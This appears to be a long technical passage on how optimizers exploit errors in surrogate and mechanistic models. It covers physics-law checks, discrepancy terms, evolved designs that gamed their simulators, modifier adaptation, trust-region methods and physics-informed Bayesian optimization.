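How well violations of physical laws indicate prediction error varies a good deal between problems. Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, measured how far predicted airflows around aircraft wing sections violated the equations of fluid flow. The rank correlation between violation and error was 0.40, 0.61 and 0.85 for three kinds of network. The highest value is partly due to that network's wide range of errors, which makes them easier to rank.

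Discarding the 10% of predictions that most violated physical laws gave about 67% of the improvement from discarding the 10% with the largest errors. Combining the violation with ensemble disagreement raised this to 91%, so the two signals evidently detect partly different errors. But in one test under changed flow conditions, the signal from the weakest network failed.

The violation of a physical law can help rank predictions without being a good target to minimize. When Jabbary and Ghanavati applied a learned correction repeatedly, the squared error in one velocity component fell from 3.92 to 2.29, while the violation rose from 0.11 to 0.62. The violation was still useful for rejecting corrections. When they accepted a correction only if it did not increase the violation, the accepted step reduced the true error in 89% of cases, though the median reduction was only 5.8%.

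Jekel, Sterbentz and colleagues (2022), in *Using Conservation Laws to Infer Deep Learning Model Accuracy of Richtmyer-Meshkov Instabilities*, found that a neural network's violations of conservation laws were barely correlated with its error. The network, built from 1,626 simulations of colliding copper parts, predicts density and velocity over time. The correlation between its error and its violation of the continuity equation, which expresses local conservation of mass, was 0.08. Changes in total mass and total momentum, which should both stay constant, correlated with the error at only about 0.2 and 0.15.

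One possible reason is that the continuity equation contains derivatives, which emphasize fine detail. A ripple in a prediction with a height of 0.01 that repeats every 0.1 units of length has a steepest slope of 0.63, while a smooth error with a height of 0.5 that repeats every 10 units has a steepest slope of only 0.31. The smaller error can therefore cause the larger violation. The conditions for the radio filter contain no derivatives, which may help explain why its score worked better.

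### Wrong predictions that obey the law

Obeying a law is necessary but not sufficient for a prediction to be correct. Suppose the network for the radio filter predicts T = 0.1 + 0.3i and R = −0.9 + 0.3i, while the true values are still T = 0.5 + 0.5i and R = −0.5 + 0.5i. The violation score is zero because the errors in T and R are identical. The prediction also conserves energy, with 10% of the power transmitted and 90% reflected. The real surface transmits 50%, so a search for a band-stop filter would overrate this design.

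The two conditions do not depend on the metal pattern. They test whether a prediction is possible for *some* surface, so the correct response of one design also passes as a prediction for any other. Similarly, Jabbary and Ghanavati point out that a smooth flow that hardly reacts to the wing can nearly satisfy the equations of fluid flow and still be entirely wrong. In the study by Jekel and colleagues, too strong a penalty on the continuity equation made the network predict zero density and zero velocity everywhere, which satisfies the equation exactly.

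A correct prediction can also have a nonzero residual. In the airflow study, even the reference solutions do, partly because the check leaves out a term of the equations. An engineer therefore has to tolerate small violations, and some wrong predictions will also pass.

If an optimizer must avoid violations of physical laws, it will favour the false optima that the check misses. Suppose a surrogate badly overrates one design in 10,000 and the check catches 99% of these. One design in a million is then both overrated and undetected, so a search over ten million designs would still include about ten of them.

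*Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) turns the violation into an error band around the prediction f(x):

f(x) ± q · (1 + λ|R(x)|)

Here R(x) is the residual, λ sets how strongly it widens the band, and q is chosen on held-out examples so that the band contains the true value with a set probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds only on average, and only if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. A design chosen by an optimizer generally does not, and if it obeys the law, its band is as narrow as possible. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calibrates the residual itself, so it needs no known solutions, but its guarantee then covers the size of the violation instead of the prediction's error.

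### Laws that cannot raise an alarm

A law built into the surrogate as a hard constraint cannot reveal false optima, because every prediction satisfies it by definition. None of these studies tested this. For example, a network for the radio filter could predict only T and calculate R as T − 1. Both continuity conditions would then hold for every design, and the score would be zero however wrong T was.

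In the separator example, the plain network's flows added up to more than the feed, so at least one of them was wrong. Projection removed this warning but left the product overestimated.

One could record the surplus before projecting, as a warning. This is less useful if the network was trained with the projection in place, which was the version that improved accuracy. The training loss then depends only on the projected flows, so training does not push the unprojected flows towards a balance, and their surplus need not indicate an error.

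A penalty during training can also weaken the warning. In the study by Jekel and colleagues, the penalty reduced violations of the continuity equation more than a hundredfold but left the errors in density and velocity about the same. It therefore makes sense to hold back at least one law for checking. For example, if the surrogate for the radio filter enforces continuity, the engineer can still check that the transmitted and reflected power together do not exceed the incoming power.

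### Plausible inputs and large changes in a nuclear surrogate

Ordinary checks can miss large changes in a surrogate's predictions. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) examined four networks that predict pressure and velocity in a heat exchanger representative of designs for advanced nuclear reactors. Each network takes 102 inputs describing the incoming fluid and the heating along the wall. Average errors on test cases were only 1.3% to 1.5%.

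The researchers then searched for small sets of input changes that would alter the predictions most, keeping every changed value within one standard deviation of its training average. The largest changes in the predictions ranged from 37% to 63%, depending on the network. For the most sensitive network, changing three inputs could alter the prediction by more than 30% in 94.5% of test cases, but random changes to three inputs did so only about 1% of the time.

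These percentages compare each network's prediction for the changed inputs with its prediction for the original inputs, not with a new simulation. The real flow would also respond to the changed inputs, so part of each difference may be correct.

Roy and colleagues call the changed inputs physically plausible because each value lies within its normal operating range. This is a weak standard, since the values also have to be plausible in combination. All the heating profiles in the training data were smooth, so a profile with a sudden jump at one point is unlike the training data even if the value there is normal.

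They also tested whether a common statistical check, which flags outputs more than three standard deviations from their usual values, would detect the altered predictions. It missed every successful case in which only one input changed. When three or more changed, it missed 0% to 28% of them.

Roy and colleagues suggest monitoring energy balance and conservation laws as a possible defence, but they did not test this. Such a check would be stronger if it also compared the prediction with the inputs. For example, a predicted flow can conserve mass along the channel and still carry the wrong amount of fluid, which only a comparison with the given inlet velocity would reveal.

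## What goes wrong when the embedded physics is incomplete

Checks based on physical laws cannot reveal an effect that the engineer left out of those laws.

Let f(x) = g(x) + δ(x), where f is the true value of a design, g is the surrogate's prediction and δ is the discrepancy, the systematic difference between the two. The brackets of the regret bound then become δ(x∗) and −δ(x′), so

regret ≤ δ(x∗) − δ(x′)

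If the embedded physics omits a loss, δ is negative. This error does the most harm when it is large at the chosen design x′, where verification reveals it. An omitted benefit makes δ positive and does the most harm when it is large at the true optimum x∗. Verification does not reveal this error because the optimizer passes over x∗.

### Creatures that exploited their simulators

An evolutionary algorithm is an optimizer that repeatedly keeps the best of a group of designs and copies them with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose algorithms surprised them. In several, the algorithm exploited a physics simulator. These simulators were mechanistic models not fitted to data, but they played the same role as a surrogate.

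| Search | What the simulator got wrong | What evolved | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming creatures (Sims) | Fast movements created energy | Bodies that twitched small parts and shot through the water | Sims patched the simulator |
| Jumping creatures (Sims) | Two corners of one body touching in a certain way triggered a large force | Bodies that hit themselves and flew into the air | Sims patched the simulator |
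| Soft robots (Cheney and colleagues) | Parts could sink into the ground between time steps, and the correction pushed them out with free energy | Bodies of only a few cells, which vibrated across the ground | More damping on contact, a larger minimum size and adjusted time steps |
| Brakes for landing aircraft (Feldt) | Forces too large for the computer to store could count as zero | Controllers that braked with enormous force | Not reported |
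| Low-energy carbon structures (Punch) | The energy formula failed for atoms in the same place | All atoms at a single point | The physicists patched the formula, and the next search broke another law |

Sims's swimmers gained energy because the simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that velocities and forces stay constant during each time step. For a mass on a spring, the simplest version of this method multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h² at every step, where h is the step length and ω the angular frequency. With 0.01-second steps, a mass that takes 6.3 seconds per swing gains 1% more energy each second, while the energy of one that swings ten times as fast grows by a factor of 2.7. The error was harmless for typical movements, but evolution favoured creatures whose movements made it large.

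In the first four cases, the program did not solve its equations correctly. The error in the carbon search is closer to missing physics, and it resembles the false minima that learned potentials have when atoms overlap. An optimizer can exploit either kind of error, so correct equations do not prevent exploitation if the program that solves them is unreliable for unusual designs.

More accurate physics would not have stopped every trick in the collection. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, they evolved tall bodies and fell over. The fault lay in the reward, since the simulator modeled the fall correctly.

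Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows that such failures happen but not how often. Researchers noticed the failures because the creatures' movements looked absurd or, in Feldt's case, because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. If an optimizer exploited a pump model that omits a 10% loss, there would be no such signs.

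### A circuit that a digital model would have missed

The best-known example of the opposite harm is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996, which Lehman and colleagues also describe. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can change. The task was to distinguish a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations the algorithm found a circuit that did this perfectly.

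Thompson then disabled the elements that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but performance got worse. The circuit evidently used some electromagnetic coupling between elements.

A digital model of the chip treats every element as a switch that affects others only through its connections. Unconnected elements therefore contribute nothing in the model, and an optimizer would have had no reason to prefer this circuit. Thompson's search could find it because it used the real chip. If he had searched on a digital model, the winning circuit might have worked exactly as predicted, and he would never have learned that the coupling could be useful.

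However, the evolved circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperatures, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. Designs that use only digital behaviour avoid this problem, which is a good reason to leave analogue effects out of the model. The omission is a drawback only if the benefit of those effects is reproducible.

A designer who wants unexpected but real solutions therefore has to examine what the model assumes about how a design will work. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk without its feet touching the ground. The researchers thought this was impossible, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another simulation, a robot arm's main motor was disabled by accident, but the arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow around so that inertia turned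 the whole robot.

Both solutions needed physics that a simpler model could easily have left out. A model of the walking robot that allowed only the feet to touch the ground would have described ordinary walking just as well, but it would have ruled out the elbow gait. Engineers often simplify a model by dropping whatever the expected solution does not use, which also removes the unexpected solutions. If they then measure only the designs that score well in the model, the new data are unlikely to reveal what is missing.

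### The simple machine

Incomplete physics also distorts the parameters that engineers fit to data. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied this with a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, but the real machine loses some work to friction:

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The loss is about 5% at x = 1 and 17% at x = 4. β is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, so its true value is 0.65. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the estimates from fitting the straight line to noisy measurements, with their standard deviations in brackets.

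| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the estimate more certain but no closer to the true value of 0.65. With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the true value is 17 standard deviations from the estimate. Only one estimate, 0.656, is close to the true value, and that is by luck, since further measurements move the estimate away again.

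A biased parameter can lead to a better decision than the true one. Suppose that effort carries a penalty of 0.05x² and an optimizer maximizes work minus that penalty. The best possible value is 1.38, at x = 4.4. With the biased β of 0.565, the optimizer chooses x = 5.65 and falls 0.11 short of that. With the true β of 0.65, it chooses x = 6.5 and falls 0.30 short. The biased estimate does better because it accounts for part of the friction that the model leaves out, as may have happened with the ball-in-a-cup robot.

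This compensation works only near the data. O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The model for its temperature after time t is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), while the true temperature is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). Suppose an engineer uses the fitted model to predict when the object is hottest. The table gives the predictions from 91 measurements, and the last column is calculated from the true formula.

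| Time range of the data | Chosen time | Predicted temperature | True temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 | 19.42 | 7.64 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 | 14.75 | 10.33 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 | 11.85 | 12.05 |

The object's true peak temperature is 12.17, reached at time 2.24. With the earliest measurements, the engineer expects a temperature of 19.42 and gets 7.64, although the model's stated uncertainty about the peak temperature is only 1.55. The engineer's choice is good only when the data extend past the true peak.

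### What a discrepancy term repairs

Statisticians often handle incomplete physics by adding the discrepancy to the model. For the simple machine, each measurement zᵢ becomes

zᵢ = βxᵢ + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where εᵢ is measurement noise and δ is a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero. This is a parallel grey-box model, except that β and δ are estimated together, along with their uncertainty.

O'Hagan reports results for measurements between 0 and 4. Predictions at x = 1.5, inside that range, are correct and improve with more data. At x = 6, outside the range, more data do not help. The prediction interval there is still wide enough to include the true value, but predictions get worse at higher effort because the discrepancy term δ returns to zero far from the data, leaving only the straight line. A discrepancy term therefore protects against exploitation mainly where a cautious black-box model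 would too.

The estimate of β becomes much less certain, and more data no longer reduces the uncertainty, but the estimate still misses 0.65. The data cannot separate β from δ, just as data could not separate the theory from the correction in the models Takeishi and Kalousis examined.

The extra uncertainty can still be useful. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a blood-flow model to data from a fuller model that included an extra resistance. As this missing resistance increased from 0.03 to 0.08, the estimate of another resistance became more biased, and more of the missing physics was treated as measurement noise. With a discrepancy term, the uncertainty was reasonable at every setting.

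To recover the true β, the engineer has to know something about the missing effect. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found the true value only with realistic assumptions about δ. In O'Hagan's version, δ and its slope are zero at x = 0, and the slope is negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. This means the machine loses nothing at first and more and more later.

*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) argues that such detailed conditions on the slope are hard to obtain. Its own method needs only the integral of the discrepancy over the data range. When given the value −0.6035, it recovers the true parameter value, 0.65, exactly. But that integral is the total work lost to friction between 0.2 and 4, which an engineer who left out friction is unlikely to know. Extrapolation is harder because it also requires knowledge of the discrepancy outside the data range.

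### An underwater vehicle with increasingly wrong physics

If the embedded physics is bad enough, a model with no physics can do better. Shaw Cortez, Vasisht and colleagues tested this on a simulated torpedo-shaped vehicle in *Domain-aware Control-oriented Neural Models for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2022). They generated the data from known equations of motion, so they could control how wrong the embedded physics was.

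Their hybrid models add a neural network to the equations of motion. The equations have the right form, but each of their eight parameters is off by a random amount, up to a set percentage of its true value. Training leaves these parameters fixed and adjusts only the network. For comparison, the researchers trained a plain neural network, a network with built-in limits on its outputs and energy, and a purely mechanistic model whose parameters they fitted to the data. They trained ten copies of each and tested them on 25 trajectories, each 50 seconds long.

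| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic, parameters fitted | 0.025 |
| Hybrid, parameters off by up to 30% | 2.63 |
| Hybrid, parameters off by up to 50% | 6.02 |
| Black box with built-in limits | 7.99 |
| Black box | 16.46 |
| Hybrid, parameters off by up to 100% | 82.70 |

The hybrids did better the closer their physics was to the truth, and the worst one did about five times as badly as the plain black box. Shaw Cortez and colleagues suggest that the worst hybrid's parameters made its equations nearly unstable, which the network had to counteract. The equation for forward speed shows how this could happen. Thrust accelerates the vehicle, and drag, which grows with the square of the speed, slows it down. If the drag coefficient is a hundredth of its true value, the predicted top speed is ten times too high, and with no drag there is no top speed.

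The network failed to cancel such errors on the test trajectories, which were about three times as long as the longest ones in training.

The exact size of the worst hybrid's error is doubtful. The paper gives a mean squared error of 82.7 with a standard deviation of 11,399, but 250 squared errors with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 1,300, so the two figures must come from different sets of results. The researchers also removed outliers.

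The mechanistic model also started from parameters that were off by up to 100%, but fitting corrected them almost completely. The worst hybrid therefore predicted poorly because its wrong values were frozen, although the data could have corrected them. Fitting could correct the parameters because the equations had the right form. If the equations had lacked a term, fitting would have produced biased values, as in the simple machine. The study measured prediction error without running an optimizer, so its results cannot show which of these models is easiest to exploit.

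### Are physical errors safer because they are foreseeable?

One argument for incomplete physics is that its errors are smooth and foreseeable, whereas a neural network's errors can go in any direction and can't be predicted from its weights. For example, an engineer who leaves out friction knows that the machine will deliver less than the model predicts, and that the shortfall will grow as the machine works harder.

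Smooth errors do limit the damage. Suppose that moving a distance d away from the surrogate's optimum lowers its prediction by at least ½md², and that the discrepancy changes by at most L per unit of distance between the chosen design and the true optimum. Moving to the true optimum then gains at most Ld − ½md², which is largest at d = L/m, so

regret ≤ L² / 2m

Halving L cuts the limit on regret to a quarter. For the simple machine with costs and β = 0.565, m is 0.1 and L is 0.17, so the regret can be at most 0.14. The actual regret was 0.11.

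Knowing where the theory fails also improves the fit. Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, from a course in nuclear physics, uses a model that ignores air resistance to estimate the strength of gravity from a falling ball. Air resistance hardly matters at the start of the simulated fall, but after one second it cancels 93% of the ball's weight. Without a discrepancy term to account for the model's error, adding measurements of speed and acceleration to those of height makes the estimate more certain around a wrong value.

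The companion page, Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, describes a Gaussian process for the discrepancy whose standard deviation at time x is c·xʳ. With r = 2, the standard deviation at 0.1 seconds is a hundredth of that at 1 second. The model therefore relies on the early measurements to estimate gravity and attributes later deviations to the missing effect. With all three kinds of measurement, the version with the strongest such assumptions almost recovers the true value of gravity.

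The reply therefore works when the missing effect sets in gradually and the engineer knows what it is, in which direction it acts and where it is small. But physical models can also fail abruptly, as the exploited simulators did because of collisions, coarse time steps and numerical overflow. Punch's collaborators had vetted their carbon model thoroughly and still did not foresee either of its failures.

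However, disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal predictable errors. Ten straight lines, each fitted to fresh data from the simple machine, would nearly agree but all be wrong in the same direction. Models that share an incorrect symmetry would agree in the same way.

The reply fails most clearly when an omitted effect starts abruptly and is the only thing that limits the design. Suppose an engineer wants the lightest solid steel column, 3 m long and free to pivot at both ends, that can carry 50 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a small truck. The model includes the strength of the steel (250 newtons per square millimetre) but not buckling, the sudden sideways bending of a slender column under load. The optimizer makes the column 16 mm thick, as thin as the strength allows. In reality, that column buckles at 0.7 kilonewtons, 1.4% of the load. The lightest column that works is 46 mm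 thick and on the verge of buckling.

A thinner column is always lighter, so the search keeps reducing the thickness until something stops it. In reality that is buckling, so the optimum lies where buckling begins. The cavitating pump was similar, with its best speed only slightly above the speed at which cavitation began. Tests on short, thick columns would fit the strength model perfectly and give no sign of the problem. L has no useful value here either, because a column just below the critical thickness carries none of the load.

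Buckling is well known, so a structural engineer would include it. For a less familiar system, the engineer can ask what stops the optimizer from going further in the model. In the simple machine, the model includes a rising penalty on effort that stops it, so a moderate error in the predicted work shifts the optimum only moderately. If nothing in the model stops the search before the edge of the permitted range, or only a limit far beyond the tested designs does, the real optimum may depend entirely on an effect the model omits.

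## Correcting an incomplete model with measurements

A model that omits cavitation can still lead to the true optimum if the engineer keeps measuring during the search. Retraining the fusion surrogate on simulations of the optimizer's own pulses was one example. Chemical engineers have long studied a similar problem called real-time optimization, in which a computer uses a model and new measurements to repeatedly adjust a running plant's settings.

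### Why refitting can miss the optimum

The obvious method is to measure the plant, refit the model's parameters, optimize again and repeat. Suppose the engineer of the cavitating pump uses the model 12v − bv³ and refits b after each measurement to match it. At v = 2 the pump delivers 11 instead of 16, so b rises from 1 to 1.625, and the model's best speed falls to 1.57. If each update moves the pump's speed halfway to the model's new best speed, it settles at v = 1.775.

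At that speed the model and the pump both give a value of 14.2, so the exploitation gap is zero. But the true slope is −8.4, so a slower speed would be better, and the regret is 0.7. Refitting has matched the model's value to the pump's but not its slope, which determines where the optimum is. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) describes the general case, in which refitting converges to a point where the measured gradients are not zero.

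According to *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020), refitting can converge to the plant's optimum only if some parameter values give the model the same optimum as the plant. The pump model meets this condition, since b = 1.55 puts its optimum at the right speed, 1.606. But the value measured at that speed implies b = 1.05, so refitting moves the pump away again. For refitting to stay at the optimum, the same parameter values must also predict the value measured there. In their review *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016) call such conditions difficult to achieve and to verify.

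### Modifier adaptation

Modifier adaptation corrects the model's slope directly, without changing its parameters. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) traces the idea to work by Roberts in 1978. Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin helped give it its modern form in *Modifier-Adaptation Methodology for Real-Time Optimization* (2009), and also tested it in experiments on a three-tank system.

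Let u be the plant's settings, f the true objective and g the model's. At the current settings uₖ, the engineer measures the gradient of f and computes the modifier

λₖ = ∇f(uₖ) − ∇g(uₖ)

The next settings maximize g(u) + λₖ·u. The added term is linear, so it changes the model's slope by the same amount everywhere and makes the slope correct at uₖ. If the model imperfectly predicts the plant's limits, such as a maximum temperature, the method corrects their predicted values and slopes in the same way.

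At v = 2, the cavitating pump has a true slope of −20, while the cubic model's slope is 0, so λ = −20. The corrected model is 12v − v³ − 20v, which decreases at every positive speed, so the optimizer turns the pump off (v = 0). There is no cavitation at v = 0, so the two slopes are equal and λ returns to zero. The optimizer then chooses v = 2 again, and the pump alternates between 2 and 0 forever.

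The usual remedy is a filter that applies only a fraction K of each new correction:

λₖ = (1 − K)·λₖ₋₁ + K·[∇f(uₖ) − ∇g(uₖ)]

With K = 1/5, the first modifier is −4, and the best speed of the corrected model is √(8/3), or 1.633. At that speed the measured slope error is −5.32, so the second modifier is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−5.32) = −4.26. The corrected model's best speed is then 1.606, which matches the true optimum to three decimals. The table shows results for other values of K.

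| Fraction applied | Speeds after v = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0, 2, 0, 2, … | Never settles |
| One half | 0.82, 1.53, 1.73, 1.41, … | Keeps alternating between about 1.40 and 1.73 |
| One fifth | 1.633, 1.606, … | Settles at the optimum |
| One twentieth | 1.91, 1.85, 1.79, … | Still at 1.63 after ten updates |

One fifth works well because the cubic model is too flat. At the optimum, the model's second derivative is −9.6 and the pump's is −49.6, because cavitation makes the true peak sharper. The best fraction near the optimum is the ratio of the two, 0.19, and the updates don't converge if the fraction is more than twice that. An engineer who has left out cavitation doesn't know how sharp the true peak is, so it is safer to use a small fraction and take more measurements.

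### What convergence guarantees

Marchetti and colleagues' review includes the method's main theorem: if the updates settle, they settle at a point that satisfies the plant's first-order conditions for an optimum. This holds even if all the model's parameters are wrong. The proof is simple for a single setting with no active limits. The corrected model's slope is zero at the final point, so g′ + λ = 0. Since λ has settled at f′ − g′, the plant's slope f′ must also be zero.

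The theorem does not guarantee that the updates will settle, as the table shows. It also covers only nearby improvements, so the method can stop at a local optimum even when there is a much better design elsewhere that the model undervalues. The plant may exceed its limits during the updates, since the method guarantees only that they hold at the end.

When maximizing, the corrected model must also have a peak at the true optimum. The linear correction term cannot turn a valley into a peak, so the model itself must curve downward there. A model that curves downward everywhere always meets this condition. The cubic does at all positive speeds, but so does the quadratic surrogate, which failed badly when the optimizer searched it without correction. The quadratic's curvature at the optimum is only 6% of the pump's, so it would need about three times as much damping as the cubic. In this example,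 the measurements protect against exploitation, and the physics reduces how many are needed. The review describes a version with no model, which requires measuring the plant's second derivatives as well.

### The cost of measuring a gradient

Sensors cannot measure a gradient directly, so engineers have to estimate it. The simplest method is to change one setting at a time and compare the results, which takes at least n + 1 operating points for n settings. After each change, the engineer has to wait for the plant to return to steady state.

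Noise makes this harder. Suppose each measurement of the pump's value is accurate to within 0.1, about 1% of the value at v = 2. A slope estimated from two speeds h apart can then be wrong by up to 0.2/h because of noise, plus about 26h because the true curve bends. The combined error is smallest at h = 0.09, where the slope can still be off by 4.6, nearly a quarter of its true size. Damping helps here too, because the filter averages several noisy gradients.

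Reusing measurements from earlier operating points also reduces the number of new measurements needed. In a doctoral thesis, Marchetti (2009) estimates gradients this way and restricts the next operating point so that the error in the estimate stays below a bound. Another approach is to measure the gradient only along a few chosen directions, which Marchetti and colleagues say worked very well on a power-generating kite. The result is then optimal only along those directions.

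Grey-box models may also reduce the number of gradients that the engineer has to measure. The review describes work on energy systems that corrects only the equations for performance and efficiency, which are much harder to model than the mass and energy balances. The method assumes that the balances are right, so an unsuspected leak, for example, would cause an error that it does not correct directly.

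### Trust regions

Damping reduces every correction by the same factor. A trust-region method instead limits how far the optimizer may move from the current point, and adjusts the limit according to how well the model predicted the last step. It compares two numbers:

ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

If the ratio is high, the method accepts the step and may allow a longer step next time. If the ratio is low or negative, the method returns to the previous point and reduces the maximum step length.

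Suppose the pump runs at v = 1.5, where its value is 14.6, and the step limit is 0.5. The cubic model predicts that moving to v = 2 will add 1.4, but the value falls by 3.6, so the method rejects the step and halves the limit. At v = 1.75, the predicted gain is 1.0, but the value falls by 0.2, so the method rejects the step and halves the limit again. At v = 1.625, the predicted gain is 0.58 and the actual gain is 0.27, which is enough for the method to accept the step. The value is now within 0.01 of the best possible, although the method still has no equation for cavitation.

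Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues prove in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* that their version of the trust-region method converges from any starting point to a stationary point or local optimum of the original, computationally intensive problem. Simulating a step that is then rejected uses only computing time, but Marchetti and colleagues point out that on a real plant, the bad settings have to be applied before the test can reject them.

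*Rigorous Surrogate-Based Optimization Strategies That Integrate Glass Box/Black Box Process Models* (Eason and Biegler, 2016) adapts trust regions to problems made up mostly of known equations. For example, a chemical plant might have explicit balances for every unit except a reactor, which only a slow simulation can describe. Eason and Biegler explain that checking the surrogate's prediction at the final design is not enough, because an exact prediction there shows only that the design satisfies the true equations. Showing that the design is optimal also requires accurate gradients.

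Their method keeps the known equations and replaces only the black-box part, with a local surrogate. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate near the current point.
2. Optimize the whole model within the step limit.
3. Run the slow simulation at the result and measure the surrogate's error there.
4. Accept or reject the step, and adjust the limit.

Unlike the ordinary test, the fourth step uses a filter, a rule that keeps a list of earlier pairs of objective and surrogate error and accepts a new point if it is clearly better than each listed pair in at least one of the two. When a step mainly reduces the surrogate's error, the method adjusts the limit by comparing actual and predicted reductions in that error instead of in the objective.

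*Trust-region Filter Algorithms utilising Hessian Information for Grey-Box Optimisation* (Hameed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuracy that the convergence proof requires. Within a region of radius Δ, the surrogate's error in value must be at most a constant times Δ², and its error in slope must be at most a constant times Δ. As the region shrinks, the surrogate becomes exact at the current point. Newer versions fit the surrogate in a separate, smaller region, so the optimizer can still take long steps in the variables of the known equations.

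A mechanistic model can serve as the starting point for the surrogate. In Pyomo's *Trust Region Framework Method Solver*, open-source software that is still a beta release, the surrogate in round k is

rₖ(w) = b(w) + [d(wₖ) − b(wₖ)] + [∇d(wₖ) − ∇b(wₖ)]·(w − wₖ)

Here d is the slow simulation and b is a simplified model that the user supplies. The two added terms make the corrected model match d in value and slope at the current point, as in modifier adaptation.

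If the user supplies no model, b is zero and the same formula still works. Misener and Biegler, in *Formulating data-driven surrogate models for process optimization*, say that the guarantee of reaching a local optimum does not depend on the choice of surrogate, but the method's performance depends on the surrogate's accuracy. The guarantee assumes a smooth simulation, and they leave noise and model mismatch to future work. The guarantee therefore applies to the optimum of the simulation, and the simulation may omit something about the real plant.

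Hameed and colleagues recently tested the efficiency of four new variants of the original method on 25 computed benchmarks and five computed engineering problems. The variants needed up to ten times fewer rounds and simulations than the original. With Gaussian processes or first-order expansions of the simulation as surrogates, they solved 92% to 100% of the problems, compared with 72% to 84% for linear and quadratic surrogates.

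*A Trust-region Funnel Algorithm for Grey-Box Optimisation* (Hameed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of pairs with a single upper bound on the surrogate's error, and this bound can only shrink. On seven problems, this simpler rule performed about as well as the filter and often better. Both methods verify every step with the black-box simulation. The two papers compared algorithms and kinds of surrogate, so they don't show how much a physical starting model would add.

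### Physics as the prior mean of a Gaussian process

Modifier adaptation and trust regions correct the model near the current point. A Gaussian process can combine all the measurements so far. Its prediction at a new point x is

μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X)·[K + σ²I]⁻¹·(y − m(X))

where X are the measured points, y the measured values, σ² the variance of the noise and m the prior mean, which is the prediction before any data. The kernel k(x, X) measures how closely the value at x should resemble those at X, and K contains the same measure for each pair of measured points. Far from all the data, k(x, X) approaches zero and the prediction returns to m(x).

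Many applications set m to a constant. If m is a mechanistic model, the result is a parallel grey-box model like the one for wave forces. For the pump, a constant equal to the average of the first three measurements would predict 5.6 at v = 5. The cubic model predicts −65, and the cavitating pump delivers −310. The cubic model's prediction is still far too high, but it is low enough to keep the optimizer away from that speed.

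However, the prior mean does not appear in the formula for the prediction's uncertainty. Wrong physics changes the prediction without widening its error band.

Bayesian optimization uses both a model's prediction and its uncertainty to choose the next measurement. Operators of particle accelerators have tested it with physics built into the model, because tuning the magnets takes valuable time and simulations never match the machine exactly.

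In *Physics-informed Gaussian Process for Online Optimization of Particle Accelerators*, Hanuka, Huang and colleagues (2020) tuned 13 magnets on SPEAR3, an electron storage ring in California, to produce a thin beam. They used a high rate of beam loss as a proxy for thinness, because electrons in a thinner beam collide with each other more often. They put the physics in the kernel instead of the prior mean, using a simulation to calculate how sharply the objective curves around its optimum, including how a change in one magnet can offset a change in another.

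| Method | Loss rate reached (mA per minute) | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, kernel from simulation | 1.67 | 30–40 | 0.5–1 min |
| Gaussian process, kernel from past data | 1.62 | 40–60 | 0.7–1.2 min |
| Robust conjugate direction search | 1.66 | about 180 | 20 min |
| Nelder–Mead simplex | 1.32 | about 160 | 2.6 min |

The first three methods found about equally good settings, given measurement noise of 0.02 to 0.04, so the benefit of physics was speed. A separate measurement confirmed that the beam was thinner. The ratio of its vertical to horizontal emittance (emittance measures the beam's spread) fell from 0.71% at the start to 0.032%, compared with 0.05% in normal operation. The prior mean was only a constant, the loss rate far from the optimum, but when Hanuka and colleagues set it to zero, the search was slower and ended at a lower value.

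### When the prior model gets worse

Boltz, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators*, put a full model in the prior mean and deliberately made it worse. They first simulated the injector of LCLS, an X-ray laser, and adjusted 13 settings to find the smallest beam. For the prior means, they used neural networks trained for different lengths of time to imitate the simulation.

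A prior that correlated strongly with the true objective sped up the first ten steps and led to a better final result than a constant prior, even though its average error was larger than the values being predicted. A prior with a correlation of −0.13 did clearly worse than the constant prior. Average error is a poorer guide than correlation to a prior's usefulness because it includes any constant offset, which does not affect the optimizer's choice.

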